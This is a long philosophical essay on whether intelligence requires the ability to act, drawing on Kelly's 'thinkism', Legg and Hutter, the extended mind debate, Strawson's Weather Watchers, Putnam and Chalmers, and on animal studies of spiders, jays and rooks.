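These cases are good evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee power, even over a cat. They don't show that Hawking was any less intelligent, and the argument works only because we still think of him as brilliant when he fails to control the cat. If intelligence were simply a matter of getting results, his failure would show that he wasn't very intelligent about cats, and it would no longer be an example of intelligence without power.

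Cegłowski also describes a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his time lying around and playing World of Warcraft. The roommate presumably had working hands and as much money as many people who achieve more, but he didn't want to do much. Results therefore depend on what an agent wants as well as on its judgement and means, and a reasoner that isn't hungry may not open any of the eight doors.

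### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he criticises a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for advanced nanotechnology two days later. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything published so far, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.

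Kelly (2017) adds that computer simulations can't remove the need for experiments. A simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and someone has to check it against the real thing, which takes real time. He accepts that a very intelligent machine would speed up science, partly by using simulations to pick the most promising experiments.

The eight-door example illustrates Kelly's point if we cover up the clue. The reasoner, whose body can open one door, then succeeds one time in eight, like the guesser, because it has nothing to read. But suppose both agents can keep opening doors until they find the food. An agent that remembers which doors it has tried needs 4.5 attempts on average, while one that forgets, and picks at random every time, needs 8. If an agent can also sniff at several doors at once and tell whether the food is behind any of them,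 it can halve the remaining doors each time and locate the food in three sniffs. Two sniffs aren't always enough, because two yes-or-no tests have only four possible results and there are eight doors.

Intelligence can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, but not below a certain minimum. Kelly is right that there is a minimum, but he sometimes overstates it, as when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. More intelligent people can find things in old data that others have missed. Johannes Kepler, for example, worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made.

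Thinkism is a mistake about how progress happens, so one can reject it without defining intelligence as the ability to act. Kelly says that an intelligence without experiments and prototypes "can have thoughts but not results". That is a serious limitation, but such a being would still think. His claim that AI must be "embodied in the world" is also about what would make it useful.

### Would a billion dollars make someone more intelligent?

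Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, seems to count a person's means as part of their intelligence. The forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals almost anywhere, without making them more intelligent in any ordinary sense. The same goes for strength, good looks and powerful friends.

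A commenter replied that Legg and Hutter's formula already ignores money, because how much money someone has is a fact about their environment. To see how this works, suppose we treat the four bodies in the eight-door example as environments and, for simplicity, weight them equally. The reasoner's average is (1 + 1/4 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.56, and the guesser's is (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.19. Giving the guesser the body that opens four doors doesn't change its average, because the average already includes that body. A universal intelligence score likewise already covers environments where the agent starts out rich and ones where it starts out poor, so a gift of money doesn't change the score.

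The post's author wasn't fully satisfied. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, between 1900 and 2020, which is a wide range of environments by most standards. Knowing when US presidents were born and died would help in far fewer environments, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. And although money is separate from its owner, strength and charisma seem to belong to the person. The commenter answered that the formula scores rules for choosing actions, which can include social skills but can't be physically strong. The author accepted this answer for the formula, but noted that Legg and Hutter had also published the informal definition without the assumptions the answer depends on.

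Both seem to be right, because they were discussing different things. The formula excludes wealth, but the sentence alone doesn't. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter make the sentence slightly more demanding by asking for a "general ability" to achieve goals, but that doesn't exclude wealth either, since money helps achieve almost any goal.

One proposed repair, from *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, is to measure how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments and divide by the resources it uses. This works well for the guesser, which scores 1/8 per door opened whether it opens one door or four. It works badly for the reasoner, which scores 1 with the first body but only 1/4 with the third, because the third body opens three unnecessary doors, even though the reasoner reads clues just as well. Dividing also requires a common unit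 for money, time and muscle, and nobody has a good one.

The forum post suggests, more promisingly, that intelligence helps an agent choose plans as well as carry them out, while wealth and charisma mainly help it carry them out. If a well-meaning person has a harmful plan, a billion dollars will help her do the harm faster, but better judgement may lead her to change the plan. Charisma is a harder case than wealth because it partly consists of knowing what to say. One way to separate out that part would be to have someone else read a charismatic person's words aloud. Any persuasive power that remains is more plausibly due to her choice of words than to her voice or face.

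### Can a notebook be part of the thinker?

The commenter's reply depends on a line between the agent and its surroundings. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that this line need not be drawn at the skin. This is the strongest objection to separating good choices from the means of carrying them out.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. They found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work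 would plainly be part of her thinking. But the button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her head.

This is Clark and Chalmers's parity argument. They argue that if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. Objecting that the button is outside the head would be circular, because the question is whether that matters.

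Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the example of Inga and Otto, who both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. Their claim depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down its contents because he accepted them at the time.

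If the guesser carried a notebook that translated the clue into a language it could read, it would find the food every time. We would then have to decide whether it had become a reasoner or was still a guesser with good equipment. Holding the body fixed doesn't settle this, because we would first have to decide whether the notebook was part of the body or the mind.

The parity argument still leaves much of the separation intact. The notebook helps the guesser choose the right door, whereas the body that opens four doors makes the choice matter less, and nobody would call opening doors thinking if it happened inside a head. Clark and Chalmers give us a reason to count some objects as part of the mind rather than the means, which is that those objects help with choosing. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates their argument into a part about processing, as when someone always uses the same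 calculator, and a part about beliefs, as with Otto. The part about processing matters more here, because a calculator does some of the working out, while an address in a notebook gives Otto a fact, much as the clue does.

### Adams and Aizawa's reply

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept the parity principle but deny that Otto's notebook satisfies it. They agree that thinking could have extended outside the head, just as some spiders digest their prey outside their bodies by injecting it with enzymes. But they say thinking is in fact more like muscular processes, which stop at a person's hands when she cuts a branch with long-handled shears, however useful the shears are.

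They give two reasons for thinking the notebook is like the shears. The marks in it mean something only because people have agreed on what written words mean, while Inga's memory doesn't get its meaning from any agreement. Otto also has to use his hands and eyes to find the page and read it, and Inga does nothing like that when she remembers.

Adams and Aizawa put their complaint as a joke in a later chapter, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They think Clark is wrong to infer that something is part of a mind from its close connection to one. A nerve is closely connected to the muscle it leads to, but it isn't part of that muscle.

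The joke is a good answer to anyone who argues from connection alone. It is less fair to Clark and Chalmers, whose argument is about what the notebook does. They also don't have to say that a pencil thinks, just as someone who believes that brains think doesn't have to say that a single brain cell knows arithmetic.

The point about meaning is stronger, but it has a consequence that many people would find hard to accept. Suppose surgeons replaced part of Inga's memory with a chip that stored addresses as English text, and the right street came to mind as quickly as before. If stored information must have meaning of its own to count as memory, the chip's contents wouldn't count. Adams and Aizawa also admit that psychologists have no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their own account is a proposal. It may be better to resist the parity argument by looking more closely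 at what memory does. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) agrees that function matters more than location, but argues that biological memory reconstructs and regulates what it holds in ways that a notebook can't.

We may not have to settle this to compare intelligence. Schools set some exams with calculators and others without, and learn something about a pupil from each kind. We can likewise test Otto with and without his notebook, as long as we say which and test other people under the same conditions. Even Clark and Chalmers accept that the brain, with the abilities it carries everywhere, is a proper object of study.

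### Whose intelligence is it when someone helps?

A helper can store information, as a notebook does, and also act, as a body does. Clark and Chalmers think that other people could, in principle, be part of someone's mind. They suggest that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They also mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell, who rarely forgot them, recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies.

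It seems more natural to say that Nell Wooden remembered the names and her husband relied on her. She had her own purposes and could have refused to help, or told him the wrong name as a joke. Most of us also trust other people less automatically than Otto trusts his notebook, so most helpers would fail Clark and Chalmers's own conditions.

Suppose the reasoner can speak but can't open doors, and a helper who can't read the clue does whatever the reasoner asks. If the reasoner says "door 6", the helper opens door 6 and finds the food. The reasoner made the whole choice, and the helper supplied the means to act on it. If the reasoner says only that the food is behind one of doors 5 to 8, the helper has to guess and succeeds a quarter of the time. A helper who could read the clue would succeed every time with the same instruction, but would be making the rest of the choice.

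We can therefore find out who is making the choices by replacing one person at a time. If any obedient helper gets the same results, the intelligence that explains them is mostly the instructor's. If the results get much worse when a particular helper is away, she was probably contributing judgment as well as labour. This is the same method as holding the body fixed, except that the helper now takes the place of the body.

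Most real cases are mixed. When the woman at the drain talks her neighbour through the job by phone, she chooses the wire and he feels it catch on the key. She deserves credit for the plan, and he does for the small corrections she couldn't have dictated quickly enough. The length of the instructions is a poor guide to how much each contributed, since "Get my key back" is a complete instruction but leaves all the thinking to him.

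Wealth can look like intelligence. A rich man who wants a theorem proved can hire a mathematician, and in one sense he has achieved a very difficult goal when she proves it. He may have shown good judgement in choosing her, but the proof depended on her ability. With the same money and the same goal, he would have had no proof if he had hired someone less able.

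## Imagined minds that cannot act at all

When neither the reasoner nor the guesser could open any doors, both scored zero, even though the reasoner could still read the clue. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines a species in the reasoner's position. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They see the sky, believe that rain is coming and want the sun to come out, but they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour. They aren't even disposed to behave, unlike a paralysed man who wants the window shut and would shut it if he recovered.

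### From having a mind to being intelligent

Strawson uses the Weather Watchers to argue that a being can have a mind without any disposition to behave. In his view, a being has a mind if it is capable of even the faintest experience, so that there is something it is like to be that being. He says plainly that he treats experience as central on intuition and does not argue for it.

A creature that felt only a dim warmth at noon would therefore have a mind, but nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence can also exist without a mind. Strawson accepts that machines without experience can calculate and play chess, but he doesn't count these as mental abilities in a machine. He describes the Weather Watchers as intelligent in his story, but his argument is about mind.

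Sleep further separates planning from the ability to act. Strawson gives reasons for the view that a man in dreamless sleep has beliefs only in the way that a compact disc on a shelf has a Beethoven quartet on it. No music is playing, and on this view nothing mental is, strictly speaking, going on in the man. A carpenter keeps her intelligence while she sleeps, so her intelligence would be more like the disc than the music.

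To draw a conclusion about intelligence, we have to add that Weather Watchers can think well or badly, and that thinking well is enough to make them intelligent. The first claim is easy to accept. Suppose a ring appears round the moon on 40 evenings out of 100. Rain follows on 30 of those 40, but on only 6 of the other 60. A Watcher who has noticed the pattern expects rain only after a ring, and is right on 30 + 54 = 84 evenings. Another always expects a dry night and is right on 64. The Watcher who noticed the pattern is the better forecaster, although neither can act on its forecasts.

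People disagree about the second addition. Chen's definition of intelligence, for example, includes benefiting from one's predictions, and the only benefit a Watcher gets from a good forecast is some time to prepare for a bad outcome.

### People who hide their pain

Hilary Putnam had already tried to separate mind from behaviour in *Brains and Behavior* (1965), using pain as his example. He was attacking *logical behaviourism*, the view that talk about minds can be translated into talk about actual or possible behaviour. He also rejected the weaker claim, made by its later defenders, that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees some link with behaviour.

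Putnam compared pain with polio. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. Doctors had been using "polio" as a name for whatever normally caused the symptoms, not for the symptoms themselves. Putnam thought that pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and groaning, so it could exist without them.

Putnam then imagined "super-spartans", who train themselves for years to suppress every wince and scream. They still report agonising pain, but in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist might object that their children cry before they are trained, so he supposed that after millions of years the children are born already speaking, knowing their multiplication tables and sharing the adults' disapproval of showing pain. Finally, he imagined "X-worlders", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know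 the word.

Behaviourists could object that nobody could ever test whether X-worlders feel pain. Putnam replied that behaviour isn't the only evidence. Suppose scientists discovered waves coming from human brains and learned to decode people's unspoken thoughts from them. If the same method turned the X-worlders' waves into coherent complaints about pain, the result would be very unlikely to be chance. The conclusion could still be revised if, for example, a second kind of wave showed the X-worlders laughing at how they had fooled us.

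This is a good argument against tying pain to pain behaviour, but X-worlders can do many other things. Holding back a scream takes self-control, and an X-worlder who gave up his principles would presumably scream. Putnam's case therefore leaves open whether a mind needs *some* disposition to behave.

Hiding intelligence would be even less like being a Weather Watcher, because doing it well takes intelligence. Suppose a woman wants to seem ignorant on a 20-question true-or-false test. If she gets every answer wrong, she gives herself away, because someone guessing would do that only about once in a million tests. To pass for a guesser, she should get roughly half right.

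In a review for the London Review of Books, Putnam called Strawson's *Mental Reality* a genuine contribution to philosophy, but one he disagreed with "wholly or in large part". Someone can reject logical behaviourism, as Putnam did, without agreeing with Strawson that experience is what makes a mind.

### A thinker without senses

A Weather Watcher can sense but not act. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks whether a being could think without ever having been able to sense. He calls such a being a *pure thinker* and supposes that it lacks even mental images.

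The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, in which a man is created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. But the floating man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so he isn't a pure thinker.

Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a system without senses that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what we can conceive is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise, and he considers several possible reasons. One is that all concepts come from sense experience. He finds this plausible for "red" but thinks the evidence is against it for "two". Another is that all thought depends on links with one's surroundings, which he finds plausible for thoughts about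 water but not for thoughts about numbers. He responds similarly to the idea that all thought involves bodily movement.

Chalmers admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive. He also thinks that a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think. That would support a causal claim about the role of sensing, not acting, in how human thought develops.

A pure thinker would have a limited mental life. It could think about numbers, causes and its own existence, and wonder what was causing its thoughts. But it couldn't fully grasp what red is or know how to ride a bicycle.

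| | Can act | Cannot act |
|---|---|---|
| **Can sense** | A woman who sees rain and shuts the window | A Weather Watcher |
| **Cannot sense** | A thinker whose proofs come out of a printer | A thinker with no inputs or outputs |

Chalmers defines pure thinkers as lacking senses, and in his basic case they have no outputs either. A printer would give a pure thinker influence, since people could read and use its proofs. Its empowerment would still be zero, because empowerment measures only effects an agent can sense. Even if thought required senses, it wouldn't follow that thought requires action, because the Weather Watchers have senses but cannot act.

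### Would anything make it true?

A behaviourist will deny that there is any fact about whether a Weather Watcher wants sun or rain, since neither desire would affect what it would do. *Interpretationists* reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a being has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour, and a Weather Watcher has no behaviour to make sense of.

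Putnam's waves are less help with Weather Watchers. His scientists could check their decoding method on humans, who can say what they are thinking, but no Weather Watcher has ever said anything. Scientists could look for one brain state that occurs whenever rain is falling and another that occurs shortly before it starts. The first is plausibly the perception of rain. The second could be expecting rain, hoping for it or dreading it, and we usually tell these apart in people by what they say and do. So scientists might work out a Watcher's beliefs fairly well and still know little about its goals.

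Strawson discusses a similar problem, in which the same computer program could model the economy of Panama or the wind around the Outer Hebrides, depending on how someone interprets the shapes on the screen. He suggests that brain processes without experience are no more *about* anything than the program is. He can therefore answer the interpretationist that a Watcher's experience determines what it wants, because hoping for rain feels different from dreading it. This answer will persuade only people who already think experience can determine what a mind wants.

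Owens (2014) defends an intermediate view, that having a belief or desire means being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. A Weather Watcher has no dispositions to act, but it might still be disposed to feel pleased when the clouds part. Someone with this view could say that such dispositions are enough for a desire, or that some dispositions to act are needed too.

### Could anyone build such a mind?

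Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat whose experience is just like yours because a computer feeds it the signals it would receive from a body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) note that some philosophers deny that such a brain would have any real beliefs. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what the vat would have to do.

A vat that kept a brain alive would have to cushion it in fluid, remove waste, and supply blood that adjusts from moment to moment to what each group of neurons is doing. The brain generates much of its own activity, so nobody could set the pumps in advance, and the brain would have to help regulate them. To reproduce normal sight, the signals it received would also have to change with every eye movement it ordered. No computer could store a response to every possible movement, so the best way to do this would be to give the brain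 real sensors that it could move.

By now the vat maintains itself and lets the brain control sensing and movement, which is what Thompson and Cosmelli mean by a body. They conclude that any working vat would be a substitute body. In their view, a brain without a body would not have experiences, just as a stomach on its own would not digest.

The part about blood and waste shows that a brain needs a lot of support to keep working, but the Weather Watchers have that support because they are living organisms. The part about movable sensors is a stronger objection. But it depends on reproducing human perception, in which seeing and moving are closely linked, and a creature with fixed eyes might see quite differently. The argument is also about consciousness. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) list it among proposals that the body's self-regulation is part of consciousness, and a further argument would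 be needed to show that intelligence requires self-regulation too.

Thompson and Cosmelli also object to relying on what we can conceive. They argue that we don't know what consciousness requires, so we don't really know what we are imagining when we imagine a brain without a body. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the Weather Watchers prove that such creatures could exist. It matters less if we use the Weather Watchers to find out what we mean by "intelligent", as Block used his conversation machine.

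### Intelligent if it had outputs

People who define intelligence as the ability to reach goals can try to include beings that cannot act by counting them as intelligent if they *would* reach their goals once they could act. This works well in ordinary cases. A chess master who is bound and gagged is still a chess master, because he would play as well as ever once freed.

A Weather Watcher is a harder case because it has no nerves leading to anything it could move. Surgeons would have to rewire it first, and the condition doesn't limit what they may change. If they could change anything, they could put a computer inside a cabbage and enable it to reach all sorts of goals, so by this definition an ordinary cabbage would already be intelligent.

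The surgeons should therefore give the Watcher a way to express its choices without making any choices for it. For the eight doors, they could pick eight of its brain states and link each one to a different door. The links would contain no information about where the food was. If the Watcher then opened the right door ten times in a row, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because a guesser would do it only about once in a billion (8¹⁰) attempts.

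Even if the surgeons cheated by waiting until after the ten trials to choose the best of the 40,320 ways to match eight states with eight doors, a guesser's chance of a perfect score would be no more than about 1 in 27,000. But the clue must take some working out. If it were only a light above the right door, sight alone would be enough to pass.

Even with this limit, the condition can give the wrong answer. A Watcher that had never moved anything might need months of practice, and if we allow unlimited practice, we may be measuring the intelligence it could develop rather than the intelligence it has now. The operation might also change its memory. An improvement could let a Watcher succeed even though it wasn't intelligent before, and damage could make an intelligent Watcher fail.

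These problems suggest that what a Watcher would do if it had outputs is evidence of its intelligence but doesn't make it intelligent. If the forecaster that noticed the ring round the moon is intelligent, that is because of how it already thinks.

### Planning a proof

Some inert beings might not need surgery to pursue goals. Suppose a pure thinker wants to prove a theorem and has two ideas. The first has a 60% chance of working and takes six hours to try. The second has a 30% chance and takes one hour. The two chances are independent.

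If it starts with the first idea, it will spend 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 hours on average. If it starts with the second, it will spend 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.2 hours. Its chance of finding a proof is 72% either way, so it should start with the second idea, even though that idea is less likely to work.

A mind that could not act in the world but worked out the steps of a proof before starting it would be planning. It could also face adverse conditions, such as a proof that broke down halfway through, and it could notice the failure and try something else.

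Whether any of this counts as action depends on what we mean by the word. Chalmers allows that arithmetic may require *mental* action, but he doubts that it requires the capacity for bodily action. We can also adapt Legg and Hutter's framework to this case by treating the part of the mind that chooses what to try next as the agent, and the part that works through each proof as its environment. The agent's choices are then its outputs, and a finished proof can earn a reward.

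This is a reasonable way to apply the framework, since Legg and Hutter already count a person's arms as part of the environment. But it widens "action" to include one part of a mind affecting another. Intelligence may well require action in that sense, but this is no reason to think it requires hands, a voice or any effect on the outside world.

A being whose thoughts simply come to it is a harder case. Strawson says that when he writes a sentence, he waits for the words to arrive from a process he knows nothing about. He also describes someone who gets stuck on a problem, spends a holiday swimming and walking, and comes home able to see how to go on. If all of a Watcher's forecasts came to it like this, it might predict the weather very well without ever deciding what to think about. It would count as intelligent if good prediction is enough, but perhaps not if intelligence requires choosing.

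### An intelligence nobody could detect

| Intelligence as | A Watcher who forecasts well | A pure thinker who plans its proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals in the outside world | Ties with every other inert being | Ties with every other inert being |
| Reaching goals if given outputs | Intelligent, if simple links would be enough | Intelligent, if simple links would be enough |
| Reaching goals, including mental ones | Intelligent only if it directs its own thinking | Intelligent |
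| Skilled physical engagement | Not intelligent | Not intelligent |

The last row is a problem for the constitutive claim, which implies that a being could prove every theorem in Euclid and still have no intelligence. Many people would find that hard to accept, but few of us have firm opinions about beings so unlike any we have met. The case should therefore count for less than one involving people or animals.

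The Weather Watchers' intelligence can't be detected from their behaviour, but it might be detectable from their brains. This matters because some people will object that the middle two rows allow for an intelligence that nobody could detect. Strawson assumes that everything with a mind is physical, so there should be some physical difference between the good forecaster and the bad one. Scientists might find a brain state in one of them that reliably came before rain, even if they couldn't tell whether it was hope or dread.

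It is also easy to be wrong about what is undetectable. Putnam discusses a favourite classroom example, the idea that everything doubled in length overnight. People could notice the change if the speed of light stayed the same, because it would seem to have halved by morning. Yet people often say that nobody could notice, because their rulers would have doubled too.

Putnam also distinguishes the conditions for talking about pain from the conditions for pain to exist. If nobody had ever winced or cried out, people might never have used the word "pain" as they do, but it doesn't follow that there would have been no pain. The same seems true of intelligence. Some Weather Watchers could be better thinkers than others even though they could never teach one another the word "intelligent".

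A definition would be seriously flawed if it counted only one of two physically identical beings in identical surroundings as intelligent, because nothing physical could explain the difference. None of the definitions in the table has to do that. If a definition allows for intelligence that can't be detected from behaviour, that is a much smaller, mostly practical problem. A psychologist who compares crows with apes can ignore inert minds, because every animal she studies does something. Even a locked-in patient who can move only an eyelid produces some behaviour.

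## Tools, hands and animal intelligence

Animals are a better test than Weather Watchers of whether intelligence consists in handling things, because an experimenter can set an animal a problem and see what it does. Tool use seems to make the results easy to judge. Most people who hear that a crow has bent a wire into a hook take that as enough evidence that crows are clever.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson, in *Creative Evolution* (1907), described intelligence as the ability to make artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and to keep varying what one makes. A stone used to chip another stone into an axe, for example, is a tool for making tools. Bergson thought that if we judged our species only by what it has always done, we would call it *Homo faber*, man the maker, instead of *Homo sapiens*.

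Bergson began with an archaeological dispute. Boucher de Perthes had announced a find of ancient hatchets in a French quarry, and people argued over whether they were hatchets or flints broken by accident. Nobody doubted that if they were hatchets, someone intelligent had made them. Bergson then ranked animals in a similar way, putting apes and elephants just below humans because they sometimes use artificial instruments, and the fox a little lower because it can recognise a trap.

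The hatchets support only the claim that action is evidence of intelligence. Flint lasts for hundreds of thousands of years, while a plan for a hunt leaves nothing to dig up, so archaeologists would rely on tools even if toolmaking were a small part of intelligence. The fox is a harder case for Bergson, because it doesn't make or hold anything. He allowed that there is intelligence wherever there is inference, and called inference the beginning of invention. But if a fox is already intelligent when it works out that a trap is dangerous, then making things is one result of intelligence, not what intelligence consists of.

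Bergson cared about tools because they can change. A crab's claw is an instrument too, and it grows, repairs itself and does its job well, but it can't become a different instrument unless the species changes. A made tool is clumsy and takes effort, but it can take any shape and serve any purpose. Aristotle made much the same point about animals that can never take off their one weapon. Bergson valued this flexibility, and he knew it could appear without manufactured tools. His example was bees that build in the open and find new arrangements to suit the place. He also warned that he was drawing his distinctions too sharply, so it is fairer to read him as describing an ideal than as setting a requirement for intelligence.

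### Intelligence as a transmitter

Astronomers working on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have a much more demanding criterion. Jill Tarter's *Life, the Universe, and SETI in a Nutshell* (2004) defines intelligence as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters". People often give the SETI criterion as the ability to build a radio telescope, but a species that only listened with its telescopes would send no signals for searchers to detect. Tarter's paper ends by discussing what to do if everybody is listening and nobody is transmitting.

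People searching for alien intelligence adopted this definition because they can't give an alien a puzzle or watch it hunt. In *Detecting Intelligence*, Tarter and Miller call it pragmatic, since we can detect a transmitter from Earth. Tarter admitted that her definitions contain all our human biases, and thought nobody could do much about that until we find another example of life.

Defining intelligence as the ability to use radio would exclude nearly everyone who has ever lived, though it is a sensible rule for pointing telescopes. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and have had radio for about 130, or 0.04% of that time. Ohio State University's *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2012), a set of lecture notes, also treats humans as very recent arrivals by this kind of criterion. Aristotle would fail it, and so would a species of brilliant mathematicians who lived under water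 and could never smelt metal. No single person can build a large transmitter, so the criterion measures what a society can do with its inherited knowledge, factories and money.

Success also depends on how long a society lasts. Suppose two equally intelligent species each build transmitters, but one runs them for a hundred years and the other for a million. If we search at a random moment in the galaxy's history, we are 10,000 times as likely to search while the second species is transmitting. Tarter concludes that any technology we detect soon will probably be far older than ours.

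### A spider choosing a route

The jumping spider *Portia* is a good test of whether an animal can plan well without tools, because it hunts other spiders and often reaches them by long detours. If it can, intelligence doesn't require tools.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) gave *Portia* jumping spiders a choice of two routes in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*. A hungry spider started on top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high, from which it could see two bent aluminium rods. Each rod rose from the floor as a pole, ran through the air and ended above a dish. One dish contained a lure, a dead spider glued to cork. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, walk across the floor and climb the correct pole. Once it left the cylinder, it couldn't see the lure again until it was well along the route.

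The experimenters took care to remove other clues. They sprayed the lure with adhesive to hide its smell, hung it from a human hair, and jiggled it with a magnet until the spider turned to look. They wiped the apparatus with acetone after each test, in case the last spider had left a trail. They had reared all the spiders in the laboratory and tested each only once, so none could have learned the answer from an earlier attempt.

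The study used 624 spiders and 12 arrangements of the rods, in six pairs. In some arrangements, a spider had to begin by walking directly away from the lure, and in others it had to walk past the wrong pole to reach the right one. In five of the six pairs, the spiders that climbed a pole chose the correct one significantly more often. In the sixth, too few spiders chose either pole for a clear result.

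Earlier research by D. E. Hill had suggested that a jumping spider that can't go straight to its prey might just head for any visible object that would bring it closer. This can't explain why spiders walked away from the lure to reach the correct pole. Perhaps a spider runs its gaze along the rod from the lure down to the floor, then heads for the place where the rod ends. Even with this simple method, the spider would find out where a route leads before taking it, and would act on that information after the prey had gone from view. This is a modest form of planning as defined earlier.

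The spiders were far from perfect planners. Many climbed neither pole, and most of those wandered about and walked off. Of those that chose correctly, 35% gave up before reaching the dish. Tarsitano and Jackson couldn't explain why spiders on the wrong route gave up more often than spiders on the right one, usually at the top of the first pole, when they couldn't see the lure from there on either route.

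None of these spiders used a web to reach the lure, though *Portia* does build webs, which some people will call tools.

### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Western scrub jays bury food and dig it up later. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge published a test of whether the birds do this to prepare for the next day. The researchers kept eight jays in cages with three rooms in a row, as Yong (2008) describes in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. Every evening they gave the birds powdered pine nuts, which a jay can eat but can't store. The birds went without food overnight, and then spent two hours of the morning in one of the end rooms. They always got breakfast in one end room and never in the other.

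After three mornings in each room, the jays got whole pine nuts and could bury them in trays of sand in either end room. They buried three times as many in the room without breakfast. They had not stored food on those earlier mornings, so they couldn't have learned from experience that storing it there would be useful.

Birds often prepare for the future without planning, as when geese fly south in response to the season. According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, researchers speak of planning only when an animal acts for a future need that differs from its present one. A cat waiting at a mouse hole doesn't qualify, because it is already hunting. This is a demanding test of foresight, but it excludes some planning in the sense used so far. A hungry person who compares two routes to a restaurant is planning in that sense, even though she is acting on a present need.

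Raby worried that the jays might have put food in one room just because they linked it with hunger. In a second experiment, the jays had breakfast in both rooms, but one room always provided peanuts and the other dog kibble. When they could store both foods, they tended to put each in the room that usually lacked it. Hunger can't explain this, since neither room left them hungry.

A sceptic can still suggest that jays have a built-in tendency to spread each kind of food around. They do have a strong urge to store things, and will bury stones if they have nothing better. The evidence for planning is therefore in where the jays put the food rather than in the burying itself, and it comes from only eight birds. But if either the jays or the spiders were planning, they did it without a tool. A follower of Bergson could insist that they planned without intelligence, but that would be hard to reconcile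 with his remark that intelligence is present wherever there is inference.

### Rooks with no need of tools

Rooks, which are relatives of crows, don't appear to use tools in the wild. But Bird and Emery (2009) found that captive rooks could use and make several kinds of tools (*Insightful problem solving and creative tool modification by captive nontool-using rooks*).

According to ABC News' *Rooks are latest bird to use tools*, the four rooks, Fry, Cook, Connelly and Monroe, first learned to get food by pushing a stone off a ledge into a tube. When the experimenters put the stone somewhere else, Fry was the first to pick it up and carry it to the tube, followed by her mate Cook and then the other pair.

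Later tasks were harder. Scientific American's *Rooks make hooks (and other tools) in labs, but not in wild* describes a tube with a platform inside that collapsed when a stone fell on it. When the rooks had only a stick too light to collapse the platform by falling, they pushed down with it. They snapped off any side branches that stopped a stick from fitting. In another task, a rook had a stone too big for the tube but could use it to get a smaller one. All four rooks did so on their first try.

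In the best-known task, a small bucket of food sat at the bottom of a clear tube. The rooks could lift it out with a wire hook, and when they had only straight wire, all four bent it into a hook.

Bird and Emery claimed that this was clear evidence of *insight*, meaning that the birds worked out the solution in their heads before acting. In a published exchange of letters, Lind and colleagues proposed *shaping* instead. An animal learns by shaping when rewards for small steps gradually build up a complicated action, as when a trainer teaches a dog to roll over. *Insightful problem solving in birds* (2009) summarises the exchange and includes Bird and Emery's reply. They conceded that shaping could explain the stone dropping, but argued that it couldn't explain hook making, because the birds had never done it before and nobody had rewarded any of the steps.

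That is a good reply to Lind, but it doesn't rule out every simpler explanation. The rooks also used ready-made hooks in these experiments, so they may have known what shape they needed. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* collects such explanations, including *chaining*, in which an animal strings together actions that have each worked before. It also covers an experiment in which four rooks dropped stones into a tube of water until a floating worm came within reach. They had dropped stones for food before, and seeing the worm rise might have encouraged them to continue. But one stone had been enough in the past, and the birds didn't try for the worm after every stone.

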